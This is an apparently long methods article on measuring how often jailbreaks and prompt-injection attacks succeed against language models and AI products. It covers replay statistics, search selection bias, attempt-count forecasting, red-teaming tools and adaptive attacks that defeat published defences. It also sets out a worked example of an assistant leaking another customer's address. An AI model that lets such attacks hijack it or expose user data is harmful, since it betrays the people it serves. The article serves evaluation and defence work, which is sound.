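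A single refusal is weak evidence of safety, because the same request can get a different reply on another try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and it refused all of them. They then sampled 100 replies to each request, using the same wording and a temperature of 0.8, the default of their software. Every request got at least one reply without a stock refusal phrase, and a stricter judge model counted 50% of the requests as successes. That figure may be too high, because some replies were incoherent or off topic, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting among many replies can multiply a judge's errors. Still, a request with only a 0.7% chance of success per try has about an even chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

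The formulas apply to one attack with one value of p, and they can mislead when someone applies them to an average. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives a way to work backwards from a published rate for K tries to an approximate rate for one:

p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K)

If 40% of goals succeed at least once in 50 tries, and every goal has the same chance per try, that chance is p ≈ 1%. This estimate is badly wrong if 40% of the goals work every time and the rest never do, which would produce the same 40%. Another 50 tries would raise the rate to about 63% in the first case and add nothing in the second.

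### What a few replays can show

If s of n replays succeed, the best single estimate of p is the share p̂ = s/n. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values around it:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Monteuuis and colleagues use this interval because the simpler textbook one is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where attack results often lie. Their printed formula divides the ± term by (1 + z²/n) twice instead of once, which makes the interval 28% too narrow at n = 10.

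| Successful replays | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 5 of 50 | 4% to 21% |
| 25 of 50 | 37% to 63% |

With ten replays, a tester can distinguish an attack that rarely works from one that works dependably, but not an attack that works 40% of the time from one that works 60%.

When no replay succeeds, a tester can put an upper limit on the replay rate p but can't show that p is zero, however many replays were run. An attack with replay rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is above 20. Any rate up to 26% remains plausible after 10 failures, up to 6% after 50, and up to 1% after 300. A tester needs 5 straight failures to rule out a replay rate of 50% or more, 29 to rule out 10% or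 more, and 299 to rule out 1% or more.

All of this assumes independent replays, so each one needs its own random seed. On a remote product, spreading the replays over a few days also helps and costs nothing extra.

### Why a search overstates its findings

Suppose the attacker model writes 200 candidate messages for the shop's assistant, and the tool sends each of them once. Unknown to the tester, 190 of the candidates work 1% of the time and the other 10 work half the time. On average the run produces 190 × 0.01 = 1.9 lucky findings and 10 × 0.5 = 5 solid ones. Each has a perfect record of one success in one try. But if the tester replays them, the average success rate is

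(1.9 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.5) / 6.9 ≈ 37%

The assistant did not change between the search and the replays. The search kept the candidates that succeeded, including some that succeeded by chance despite a low success rate. When a tool tries each candidate once, the average replay rate of its findings is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, where p is a candidate's chance of succeeding on a single try. The average weights each candidate by p because p is also its chance of becoming a finding.

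Longer searches make this worse. If the attacker model writes 2,000 candidates and still only 10 are good, the run yields about 20 lucky findings and 5 solid ones, and the average replay rate falls to 11%. The rate also falls as a product improves and good attacks become scarce, though the tool may still report many findings, most of them flukes.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that successful prompts, when sent again, produced harmful replies only about 20% of the time. The researchers had read the flagged replies themselves, so mistaken flags during the search probably explain little of the drop.

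The remedy is to replay every finding and count only the replays. In the 200-candidate example, replaying each finding ten times takes about 70 more messages. A lucky finding has a 90% chance of failing all ten replays, and a solid one has a 0.1% chance. The original success is excluded because the attack would not be on the list without it. If it were included, a finding that failed all ten replays would have a record of 1 in 11 and look like a weak attack, when its unbiased record is 0 in 10.

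Reporting the best of several replayed findings brings the bias back. Suppose a tester has 20 findings that each work 30% of the time, replays each one ten times, and reports the best. There is a 62% chance that at least one works in 6 or more of its ten replays. The tester should replay the chosen finding again and report the rate from the new replays.

Replaying findings does not recover attacks that the search missed. In the example, five of the ten good candidates failed on their only try and appear in the log as failures.

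### Repeating every attack

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) at Fuel iX, a TELUS Digital product, proposed repeating failed attacks as well as successful ones. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, they measure each attack's success rate, which they call its discoverability, instead of only counting how many attacks in a batch succeed. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times, word for word and with no earlier conversation, to an application that also ran on GPT-4o, for a total of 19,200 tries. Many of the attacks hardly ever worked, and a smaller group worked fairly often.

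The average of the 384 rates estimates the same quantity as the usual success rate from one try per attack. Repeating the attacks also shows how much the rates vary from attack to attack. The average is 10% whether every attack works 10% of the time or a tenth of the attacks always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker can rely on the attacks that work, and a developer has a short list of attacks to defend against.

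Freenor and colleagues tested whether the extra detail helped improve an attacker. They gave a language model pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates and had it add to the attacker's instructions based on those pairs. The new attacks worked more often than those from a version that labelled each attack by a single try. A likely reason is that a single try can label attacks wrongly. If two attacks work 60% and 10% of the time, one try of each puts them in the right order 54% of the time, in the wrong order 4% of the time, and ties them the other 42%.

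The experiment used GPT-4o as the attacker, the target and the judge, all at temperature 1, so inconsistency in both the target and the judge affects the measured rates. Freenor and colleagues chose 50 repeats mainly to save computation and found that further repeats hardly changed the estimates. However, if an attack succeeds 25 times out of 50, the confidence interval for its success rate still runs from 37% to 63%.

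The larger obstacle is that every repeat uses up a message that could have tested a new attack. Sending all 200 candidates 20 times takes 4,000 messages. Sending each once and then replaying the seven or so findings 20 times each takes about 340, but misses half of the good ones. The second plan is usually enough for a developer who wants a few real faults to fix, but not for a researcher who wants to compare two attacker models, because the missed attacks are part of what the comparison should measure.

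### Predicting many tries from a few

A determined attacker may make thousands of tries, but few testers can run that many for every goal. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use 100 tries per goal to predict the result of 1,000. Each try uses a newly drawn attack and gets a new reply and a new verdict, so p measures how often a method reaches a goal, not how often one recorded finding replays.

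Putting each goal's success rate over the 100 tries into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives poor predictions for goals with no successes, because it estimates p as zero and so predicts no success however large N is. A goal with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

The method of Feng and colleagues, called SABER, estimates how p is spread over all the goals together. It assumes that the values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and finds the curve that best fits the counts of successes. A goal with no successes then counts as one whose p is probably small. Under this assumption, the share of goals still unreached after many tries shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), which gives a simple forecast from n tries to N:

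ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

If an attack has reached 80% of the goals after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is about 90%. The tenfold increase multiplies the unreached 20% by 0.1^0.3, or about one half, which leaves about 10% unreached.

Feng and colleagues checked the forecasts on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two targets and two judges. SABER's average error over the 12 combinations was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method, and its largest error was 6 points. The table gives the results against GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges.

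| Attack method | Reached in 1,000 tries | Obvious forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack suffixes | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes to the text | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to use known strategies | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

ADV-LLM did better than the random changes when each had a single try. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries and were 17 points ahead by 1,000. A tester who ranks attack methods by one try per goal may therefore pick the wrong one to represent an attacker who tries many times.

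The forecast assumes independent tries with a fixed p, so it doesn't suit attacks that adapt to earlier replies. The fitted α applies only to one set of goals, one attacker, one target and one judge, and changing any of them requires a new fit. Because N^(−α) shrinks towards zero, the formula also implies that attackers eventually achieve every goal, which can't be right for goals that the product makes impossible. If the shop's lookup tool checks who is asking, for example, no number of messages will get another customer's order out of it. There is evidence for forecasting from 100 tries to 1,000, but a forecast from 100 to a million assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond that range.

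The forecasts also contain the judges' mistakes, because Feng and colleagues used the same judges to score the full 1,000 tries. Changing the judge lowered the measured result for random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B from 97.6% to 88.0%, a bigger difference than any of SABER's errors.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each number must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but they would still cover different lengths of time.

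Comparing 392 tries with a single reply is not coherent. The method that got only one reply had produced 500 versions of each prompt along the way, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of those as a fairer test.

They also show that two coherent measures of the same model can give conflicting results. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 replies per request under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which becomes large over 49 tries. A company that raised its product's temperature and tested each request once would see no change, but an attacker who retried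 would succeed on more requests.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing the number of tries each was allowed. At first, an attack that rewrites the request up to 25 times had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for DeepInception, a fixed science-fiction template with one try. When both could produce at most five replies, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

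Validity can fail even when the tries match. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" requests in a published benchmark that had reported success rates above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most ask whether the model can do something, such as write talking points for a speech, without asking for anything specific. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, answering one of the ten would clearly break the rules, seven would be borderline and two would be fine. A high success rate on such a list shows mainly that the models answer ordinary questions. Validity also fails when a judge makes more mistakes on one target than on another.

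In the shop, the most likely mistake is comparing a search's success rate with a replay rate. In the 200-candidate example, 3.5% of the search's messages succeed, and its findings work in 37% of replays. If the tester compared Monday's search with Tuesday's replays, the assistant would seem to have become about ten times easier to attack, even though it hadn't changed.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

Under the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026, third-party text that hijacks a user's agent qualifies for payment only if it works at least half the time. OpenAI sets no percentage for the programme's other categories and gives no reason for this one.

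Triage takes much less work with a high replay-rate threshold. If an assessor tries a reported attack five times, an attack with p = 0.5 works at least once in 97% of cases, and an attack with p = 0.05 in only 23%. To be 95% sure of seeing the weaker attack work at least once, the assessor would need 59 tries, each of which may involve a slow agent that browses real pages. A high threshold also excludes the lucky findings that a long automated search produces in large numbers.

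The same numbers apply after a repair. If an attack used to work half the time, five failed replays in a row are good evidence that it has stopped working. If it used to work 5% of the time, similar evidence takes 59 failed replays in a row.

The case against the rule is that a 5% attack can be serious when it is easy to repeat. An attacker has to plant hostile text on a web page only once, and every agent that visits is another try. If 1,000 agents read the page, an attack with p = 0.05 hijacks about 50 of them. An attack with p = 0.5 hijacks about 500, but 50 is still too many for a company to ignore. Direct attacks can also be cheap to repeat. According to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a run with up to 100 tries on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

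How serious a low rate is depends largely on what a failed try costs the attacker. Suppose each failure carries a probability d that somebody notices and shuts the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

For p = 0.05, this is 84% if d is 1% and about 10% if d is 50%. A weak attack is therefore a much bigger problem in a product that ignores failed attempts than in one that reacts to them, and a fixed threshold on p doesn't account for that difference.

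The threshold is also less precise than it seems, because OpenAI doesn't specify the number of tries. The table shows how often an attack would pass if it had to succeed on at least half of them.

| True replay rate | Passes with 2 tries | Passes with 10 tries | Passes with 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 56% |
| 70% | 91% | 95% | 99.9% |

A reporter could also run the ten-try check several times and submit the best result. If the check is run four times, an attack that works 30% of the time has a 48% chance of passing at least once. The decision therefore has to be based on the assessor's own replays, since the reporter's may be a selected sample.

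Under a better rule, reporters would state how many fresh replays they ran and how many succeeded. Five successes in 100 replays put the replay rate between 2% and 11%, which is enough to show that the attack is real and to estimate how many users it could reach. OpenAI could still let reports qualify automatically at 50%, but accept lower rates when the harm is severe and the attacker can retry with almost no effort or expense.

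## What recording and replaying an attack shows

A tester can replay the attack on the shop's assistant in several ways, and each has its own replay rate. The fifth message might never work when the tester sends it alone, yet work four times out of five at the end of the recorded conversation, even if the assistant hasn't changed. A replay rate therefore means little without a description of what the tester sent and the target's state at the time.

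### What a transcript has to hold

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a public collection of recorded attacks. Each record contains the goal, the prompt, the target's reply, the verdict and the number of queries the search made. This is enough to resend a single prompt to a bare model, because the benchmark also fixes the system prompt, sets the temperature to 0 and by default limits replies to 150 tokens.

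An attack on a whole product needs a longer record.

| Part of the record | Why a replay in the shop needs it |
|---|---|
| Every message and reply, including refusals | The fifth message answers the fourth reply |
| System prompt | A new instruction could stop the assistant from offering help with deliveries |
| Tool definitions | If the developers rename the lookup tool, recorded calls to it may cause errors |
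| Tool calls and their outputs | They show which lookup returned the other customer's order |
| Full text of retrieved help articles | An article may have prompted the offer, and its text can change while its address stays the same |
| Versions of the target model and the judge | Without them, a new verdict could come from either |
| Sampling settings and any seeds | An attack recorded at temperature 1 may never work at 0 |
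| Accounts, orders, clock and stored notes | The attack depends on chairs that haven't arrived yet |
| Date, time and error messages | They help to match a failure with an outage or a change to the service |

The log should hold each request exactly as the program sent it, because an attack tool may add a template or drop old messages before sending. Recording the product version also helps. Promptfoo, for example, lets testers tag a run with details such as the identifier of the code version under test, and saves the tags with the results.

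The state of the environment is harder to store than text. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, can return the target agent to a clean snapshot between attacks, but for a shared agent it does this only when the attacks run one at a time. The snapshot may not cover an outside database, so the shop would still have to restore its orders separately. For agents that work on isolated computers, UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* has an option to keep those computers after the test ends, so the tester can copy their files.

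### Four ways to replay one attack

The four replays differ in how much of the recording they reuse.

| Replay | Taken from the recording | Produced again |
|---|---|---|
| Last message alone | Message 5 | One reply and its verdict |
| Script | Messages 1 to 5 | All five replies and the verdict |
| Inserted history | Messages 1 to 5 and replies 1 to 4 | The fifth reply and its verdict |
| Re-judging | All messages and replies | The verdict |

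**Sending the last message alone** fully replays a finding from PAIR or TAP, because the target originally saw each prompt in a fresh conversation. In the shop, the fifth message sent alone accepts an offer that nobody has made. If it works anyway, an attacker needs only one message, and the finding is more serious than it appeared from the transcript. If it fails, the full attack may still work.

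Chao and colleagues used this kind of replay to test defences, sending prompts that had worked on an undefended model to the same model with a defence added. One defence was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. On Vicuna, the filter cut the success rate of GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search that adds a string of odd-looking characters to a request, from 80% to 3%. PAIR, which writes ordinary prose, still succeeded 69% of the time with the filter in place. They caution that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the attacker cannot respond to the defence.

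Recorded prompts may also stop working for reasons unrelated to the defence. This may have happened to many of PAIR's prompts on GPT-3.5. Their success rate fell from 71% to 17% with the same filter, although the filter had no effect on PAIR's prompts on Vicuna and little on GPT-4. The paper doesn't report rerunning them on the undefended GPT-3.5, which could have settled the question. A tester who replays recordings against a new defence should therefore also replay them on the same day with the defence switched off.

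In a **script** replay, the tester sends the attacker's five messages in order to a live target, whatever it replies. On Monday, the assistant's second reply refused to open the order without an order number. In its third message, the attacker model claimed that the number was on a lost receipt and asked what else would do. On Tuesday, the assistant's second reply was also a refusal, but it suggested phoning the support line and didn't request an order number. The tester still sent the third message about the lost receipt. The assistant asked which number the customer meant, but the fourth message didn't answer the question, and the fifth accepted an offer that the assistant had never made. The replay failed even though the lookup tool still didn't check who was asking.

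A successful script is strong evidence because it shows the recorded messages can still cause the leak in the current product. A failed script could mean that the developers fixed the fault or that the conversation went differently. The tester should check where the new replies first stop fitting the recorded messages.

Scripts work better when they are written to be independent of the replies. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which tests chatbots in conversations about mental health, simulates a user who can follow a preset path of rising stress regardless of the chatbot's answers. A message about a worsening week makes sense after almost any reply. In a second mode, the simulated user responds to the chatbot's last message, and a recording of that conversation would be much harder to reuse. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* calls its scripted attacks deterministic, but this can apply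 only to the messages the attack sends.

The tester can instead insert the recorded conversation, including the assistant's four old replies, and have the assistant answer only the fifth message. That message then always fits the replies before it. This replay tests whether the assistant still leaks the address from that point. It can't show that an attacker could reach that point, because the current assistant may never produce the old replies.

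The final lookup still has to run live, because a recorded output would hide a repair to the tool.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) notes that most multi-turn benchmarks use static test cases rather than tests that adapt to the target. A good score on a fixed conversation can mean that the target handles a history it would never have created itself.

Inserting old replies also requires an interface that accepts a whole conversation. Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* says the tool resends the full transcript on every turn if the target keeps no history, but can send only the newest message if the target keeps its own. In the second case, a tester using the shop's chat window would have no way to insert the old replies. Promptfoo calls resending the transcript "replay mode", but this doesn't replay a recorded attack, because an attacker model still writes each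 new message.

The last option, **re-judging**, scores the stored replies again without querying the target. It can show that a verdict was unreliable or that a new judge is stricter, but not how the current product behaves. Changing the judge can greatly change the result. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for attacks in less widely spoken languages with keyword matching, and 2.7% with a language model as the judge.

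### Using the replays together

The gap between the script and the inserted history shows which part of an attack is fragile. In the shop, suppose the second reply asks for an order number 60% of the time, the fourth offers help with deliveries 50% of the time when the conversation gets that far, and the fifth message then works 80% of the time. If any reply that doesn't fit ruins the attack, the script succeeds

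0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%

of the time, while the inserted history succeeds 80% of the time. The last step is dependable and the route to it is not.

Checking a repair also takes fewer runs with the inserted history. If its success rate were still 80%, two failures in a row would happen only 4% of the time. At the script's 24%, it takes 11 failures in a row to get below 5%. But the two replays can give different results. If the developers only change the system prompt so that the assistant stops offering help with deliveries, the script may fail every time while the inserted history still works 80% of the time. In that case, the change has blocked this route to the fault, but an attacker who finds another route can still exploit it.

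When both replays fail, the tester should run them on the old version of the assistant, if it is still available. If they work there, something in the new version stopped them, though it may be a change in how the assistant words a reply rather than a fix. If they fail there too, the recording or the test environment is probably broken.

In ordinary software, replaying a stored attack can reveal that a repair failed. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of security faults in Node.js packages, pairs faults with stored programs that trigger them. For 94 published security notices, the stored program still worked on the version that the notice listed as repaired. Some notices may have named the wrong version, so the researchers also tried the latest release of each package. In two packages, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week, the attack still worked although every notice listed the release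 as safe. A successful replay against an AI product after a supposed repair is similarly strong evidence that the repair failed, provided the judge was right to count it as a success. A failed replay is much weaker evidence that the repair worked than it would be for a program that always behaves the same way.

### What the tools run again

Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* distinguishes rerunning saved tests from generating new ones. The command "redteam run" generates a set of tests and runs them, "redteam eval" reruns the saved set, and "redteam run --force" generates a new set. Promptfoo recommends rerunning the saved set for comparisons over time, because new tests add variation that can hide a change in the product or look like one.

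For adaptive attacks, however, the saved test doesn't seem to contain the whole attack. According to a check in a copy of Promptfoo's source code on DagsHub, a code-hosting site, a saved Crescendo test holds the original request and the name of the Crescendo attacker, which the tool then has to run. The code saves an iterative single-prompt attack the same way. Promptfoo's *Architecture* fits this reading, since it describes a tool that sends an attack, evaluates the reply and then generates a follow-up from the earlier attempts.

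Running "redteam eval" on such a test therefore replays the attack only partially. The goal and the starting request stay the same, but the attacker model writes new messages. The source code is from 2025 and Promptfoo may have changed it since, so a tester should run the command twice and compare the messages that reached the target. This matters for anyone who copies the configuration in Promptfoo's guide to detecting drift, because it includes jailbreak:meta and jailbreak:composite, which Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists as dynamic. Simple encodings and fixed templates don't have this problem because they need no attacker model.

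The guide's example of a daily automated check uses "redteam run" on a fresh machine, so each day's check will probably begin with new tests unless the team stores the generated test file with its code.

Promptfoo's retry strategy reuses attacks that worked earlier, which the tool calls failed tests because the product failed them. According to Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy*, the tool finds earlier failures under the same target label, mixes them with newly written tests, removes duplicates and keeps the most relevant ones up to a set number. If the tester asks for five tests, some earlier attacks may be left out. Strategies that run later can then use the selected tests as starting points for new attacks, so an earlier attack may reach the target in a different form.

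The history is also easy to lose. The tool looks for old failures only in the database on the tester's own computer, so it can't find them from a colleague's computer or a fresh machine in an automated pipeline. It also can't find an assistant's earlier failures if the tester gives that assistant a new label. Retry is useful for retesting old weaknesses, but a team that needs to know whether a particular finding still works should export that transcript and resend it.

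PyRIT keeps a fuller record. According to the online course *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* (2026), which covers an older version of the tool, PyRIT stores every prompt, reply and score in a database for later analysis and replay. Several of the course's example programs keep that database only in memory, so testers who copy them lose the recording when the session ends. The component that sends a list of stored prompts is for single-turn attacks. If a tester used it on the messages from a Crescendo conversation, it would send each message separately, which is a replay of the first kind and not a script.

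Most of garak's tests use fixed prompts, so rerunning them with the same version of the tool sends the same attacks. One exception, listed in *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale*, is atkgen, which uses a trained attacker model. If the tester hosts the model, garak's settings for the seed and the number of replies are most of what the tester needs for a replay.

Inspect can re-judge stored logs. Its eval-retry command is for evaluations that stopped before they finished, so it completes the original measurement rather than producing a second, independent one.

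### How recordings age

A recorded attack may stop working as the product changes. JailbreakBench reports an early measurement using GCG prompts found on Vicuna. When sent to OpenAI's models, the prompts succeeded on 47% of the goals with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. Chao and colleagues reported that after the prompts became public, the success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5% in a test dated June 5, 2024. Since GPT-4 had started at 4%, nearly all of the fall must have come from GPT-3.5.

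They thought safety patches were the likely cause. This is plausible, partly because they had given the prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them. The original tests used date-stamped versions of both models. If the later test used the same versions, OpenAI changed something, such as a filter, without changing the model's name. Either way, the fall doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had become hard to attack. In the paper's main results, a different method combining a handwritten template with random search achieved 93% of the goals on GPT-3.5.

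A low success rate is evidence of ageing only if the same attack once worked on the same target. A popular template called AIM worked for 90% of the goals on Vicuna and for none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had patched its models against it. But AIM also failed every time on Llama-2, whose published weights don't change, so some models may have resisted it from the start.

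AIM came from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak prompts from early 2023 to 2024. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the site's votes as a signal of how well each prompt worked over time, because users could change their votes at any time. The votes probably lag behind changes in how well a prompt works, since someone who voted for it in spring has little reason to return in autumn to report that it has stopped working.

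Two studies from 2026 give newer but less direct evidence. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell as the models became newer. It compared different models rather than replaying one set of recordings against one product over time. It also found that some smaller models resisted attacks because they couldn't follow complicated instructions. A shop that switched to a smaller model might therefore see its old recordings fail even though the new model is no better at protecting customer data.

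*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of static templates almost never worked on either model in its title. Tree search, which adapts to the target, still succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on the three models tested. This difference is consistent with developers having trained their models against well-known templates, but the study has no earlier results for the same prompts, so it can't show how fast they became less effective.

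Resistance can also fall in a newer version. In the same study, one-shot persuasion worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. These rates are for a type of attack and not for individual recordings, but they are a good reason to keep recordings that no longer work, since they take up little space and may work again after an update.

### Who should see the recordings

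JailbreakBench published its prompts because earlier studies had often withheld theirs, so other researchers could not check the results. It argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines could supply most of the harmful information, and that developers could train safer models on the prompts. The first argument is weaker for a finding against a particular product. If the shop published its transcript before repairing the lookup tool, it would give attackers a tested way to get customers' addresses.

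Publishing the recordings also makes them less useful as a test. Once developers can train on a set of prompts, a lower attack success rate may mean only that they blocked those prompts. The researchers hoped the recordings would provide both a stable basis of comparison and a source of training data, but training on them makes the comparison less reliable.

MLCommons took the opposite approach with its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues withhold the prompts, templates, code and even the names of the attacks, but publish the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and overall grades for each model. They treat every release as irreversible and note that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model once an attack on it is public. MLCommons keeps the full prompts, replies, human labels and scores, which authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine under controlled conditions.

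An auditor with access to that archive could re-judge the replies or resend the prompts, but an ordinary reader can do neither. How well the results can be checked therefore depends on who gets access and how often. The reviews done before version 1.0 appeared included a member organisation's review of the attack programs. That review is useful but less independent than a check by someone outside the consortium.

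The archive would also help with disputes about old results. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies define success differently and partly because newer models resist older attacks. Re-judging the stored replies would show how much of the difference in rates comes from the definition of success.

Replaying a private recording on a hosted model reveals its text to the company that runs the model. MLCommons limited its first version to open-weight models partly so that it could control who kept the prompts. A shop that builds its assistant on another company's model can't avoid this exposure, but it can check how long that company keeps requests and whether it trains on them.

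For a fault in a single product, delaying publication is often better than permanent secrecy. The *X.js* researchers reported the two unrepaired packages to their maintainers and are withholding the names and attack programs until the public notices are correct. The shop could likewise give the full transcript to its developers and an outside auditor immediately, then publish a description of the fault after the repair. The planted address belongs to a fake account, so the auditor can see the whole leak without seeing a real customer's data.

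## What a fresh adaptive run measures

Suppose the shop's developers respond to Monday's leak by blocking the wording of the recorded fifth message, without repairing the lookup tool. The attack then fails in all 50 replays, but another wording may still work, and running the attacker again (regeneration) tests for that. Both results can be correct even if they conflict, because a replay tests only the old attack, while a fresh run measures what one attacker can find now with a given amount of effort.

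### Defences that stop only old attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, including a likelihood filter, which rejects improbable text as a perplexity filter does. The filter blocked all 100 prompts when they added the same precomputed string of characters to every goal, but none of the 100 prompts that their genetic search optimised against it. With the filter in place, the success rate fell from 32% to 0% for the fixed string, but only from 74% to 72% for the search.

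This is weaker evidence for adaptation than it looks, because the search builds its prompts from ordinary sentences, which pass the filter anyway. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the final prompts from all their searches to every safeguard, the filter blocked none of the 800, including those from searches that had never been run against it. Excluding the strongest safeguard, a search's final prompts did only about 2 percentage points better against the safeguard used in that search than against the others. A recorded list with a few attacks in plain prose would have exposed the filter's weakness just as well.

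The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks both prompts and replies. It let through 3% of the genetic search's attempts, but 19% of those by the study's other attacker, a language model. Both attackers adapted to the guard, and the language model tried far fewer prompts per goal, so its higher success rate can't be explained by more attempts. The guard usually flags the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, but the language model rewrites the request itself until it looks harmless. A team that ran only the genetic search would have concluded that the guard stops almost all attacks.

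In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Some add instructions to the prompt or train the model on known attacks. Others filter the text or run a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. For each defence, they chose the methods that seemed most promising from four options: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning (which trains the attacker model on its own results), an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

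Part of the work used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, hostile instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with a fresh evolutionary search, with up to 800 queries for the search on each of 80 scenarios. The median excludes scenarios in which the search failed.

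| Target and defence | Fixed template | Fresh search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B trained against injection) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

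The old template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, so its results couldn't show whether Spotlighting helped. Spotlighting reduced the fresh search's success rate by 28 percentage points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the template, because the template is one fixed text and the search could make repeated attempts. Half of the successes on undefended Gemini took 13 queries or fewer. The search generates eight candidates at a time, so these successes probably came by the second round, before the search had much feedback from the target.

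CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, separates adaptation from retries more clearly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then used some of the user tasks to write attacks for this model, and tested the attacks on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. AgentDojo counts one attempt per scenario, so retries during the test did not cause the rise. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated environments, which the red-teamers had not used when writing them.

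In a separate test, CAISI left the attacks unchanged and tried each one 25 times on five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If the attacks had succeeded 57% of the time on every task, 25 tries would have brought the average to almost 100%, so at least one task must have been much harder than the rest.

Nasr and colleagues concede that filters still have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. Many of these attackers copy prompts they find online instead of adapting their attacks. Replaying a collection of public attacks is a good measure of that threat, but it gives little information about the threat from someone willing to spend an afternoon attacking one product.

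### Success rates by number of attempts

Some AI companies now publish how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic groups its tests of coding, computer use and browser use in one system card under "Robustness against adaptive attackers across surfaces". The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, an injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

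The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compares several models on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | not quoted | 16.5% |
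| GPT-5.6 Sol | not quoted | 20.0% |
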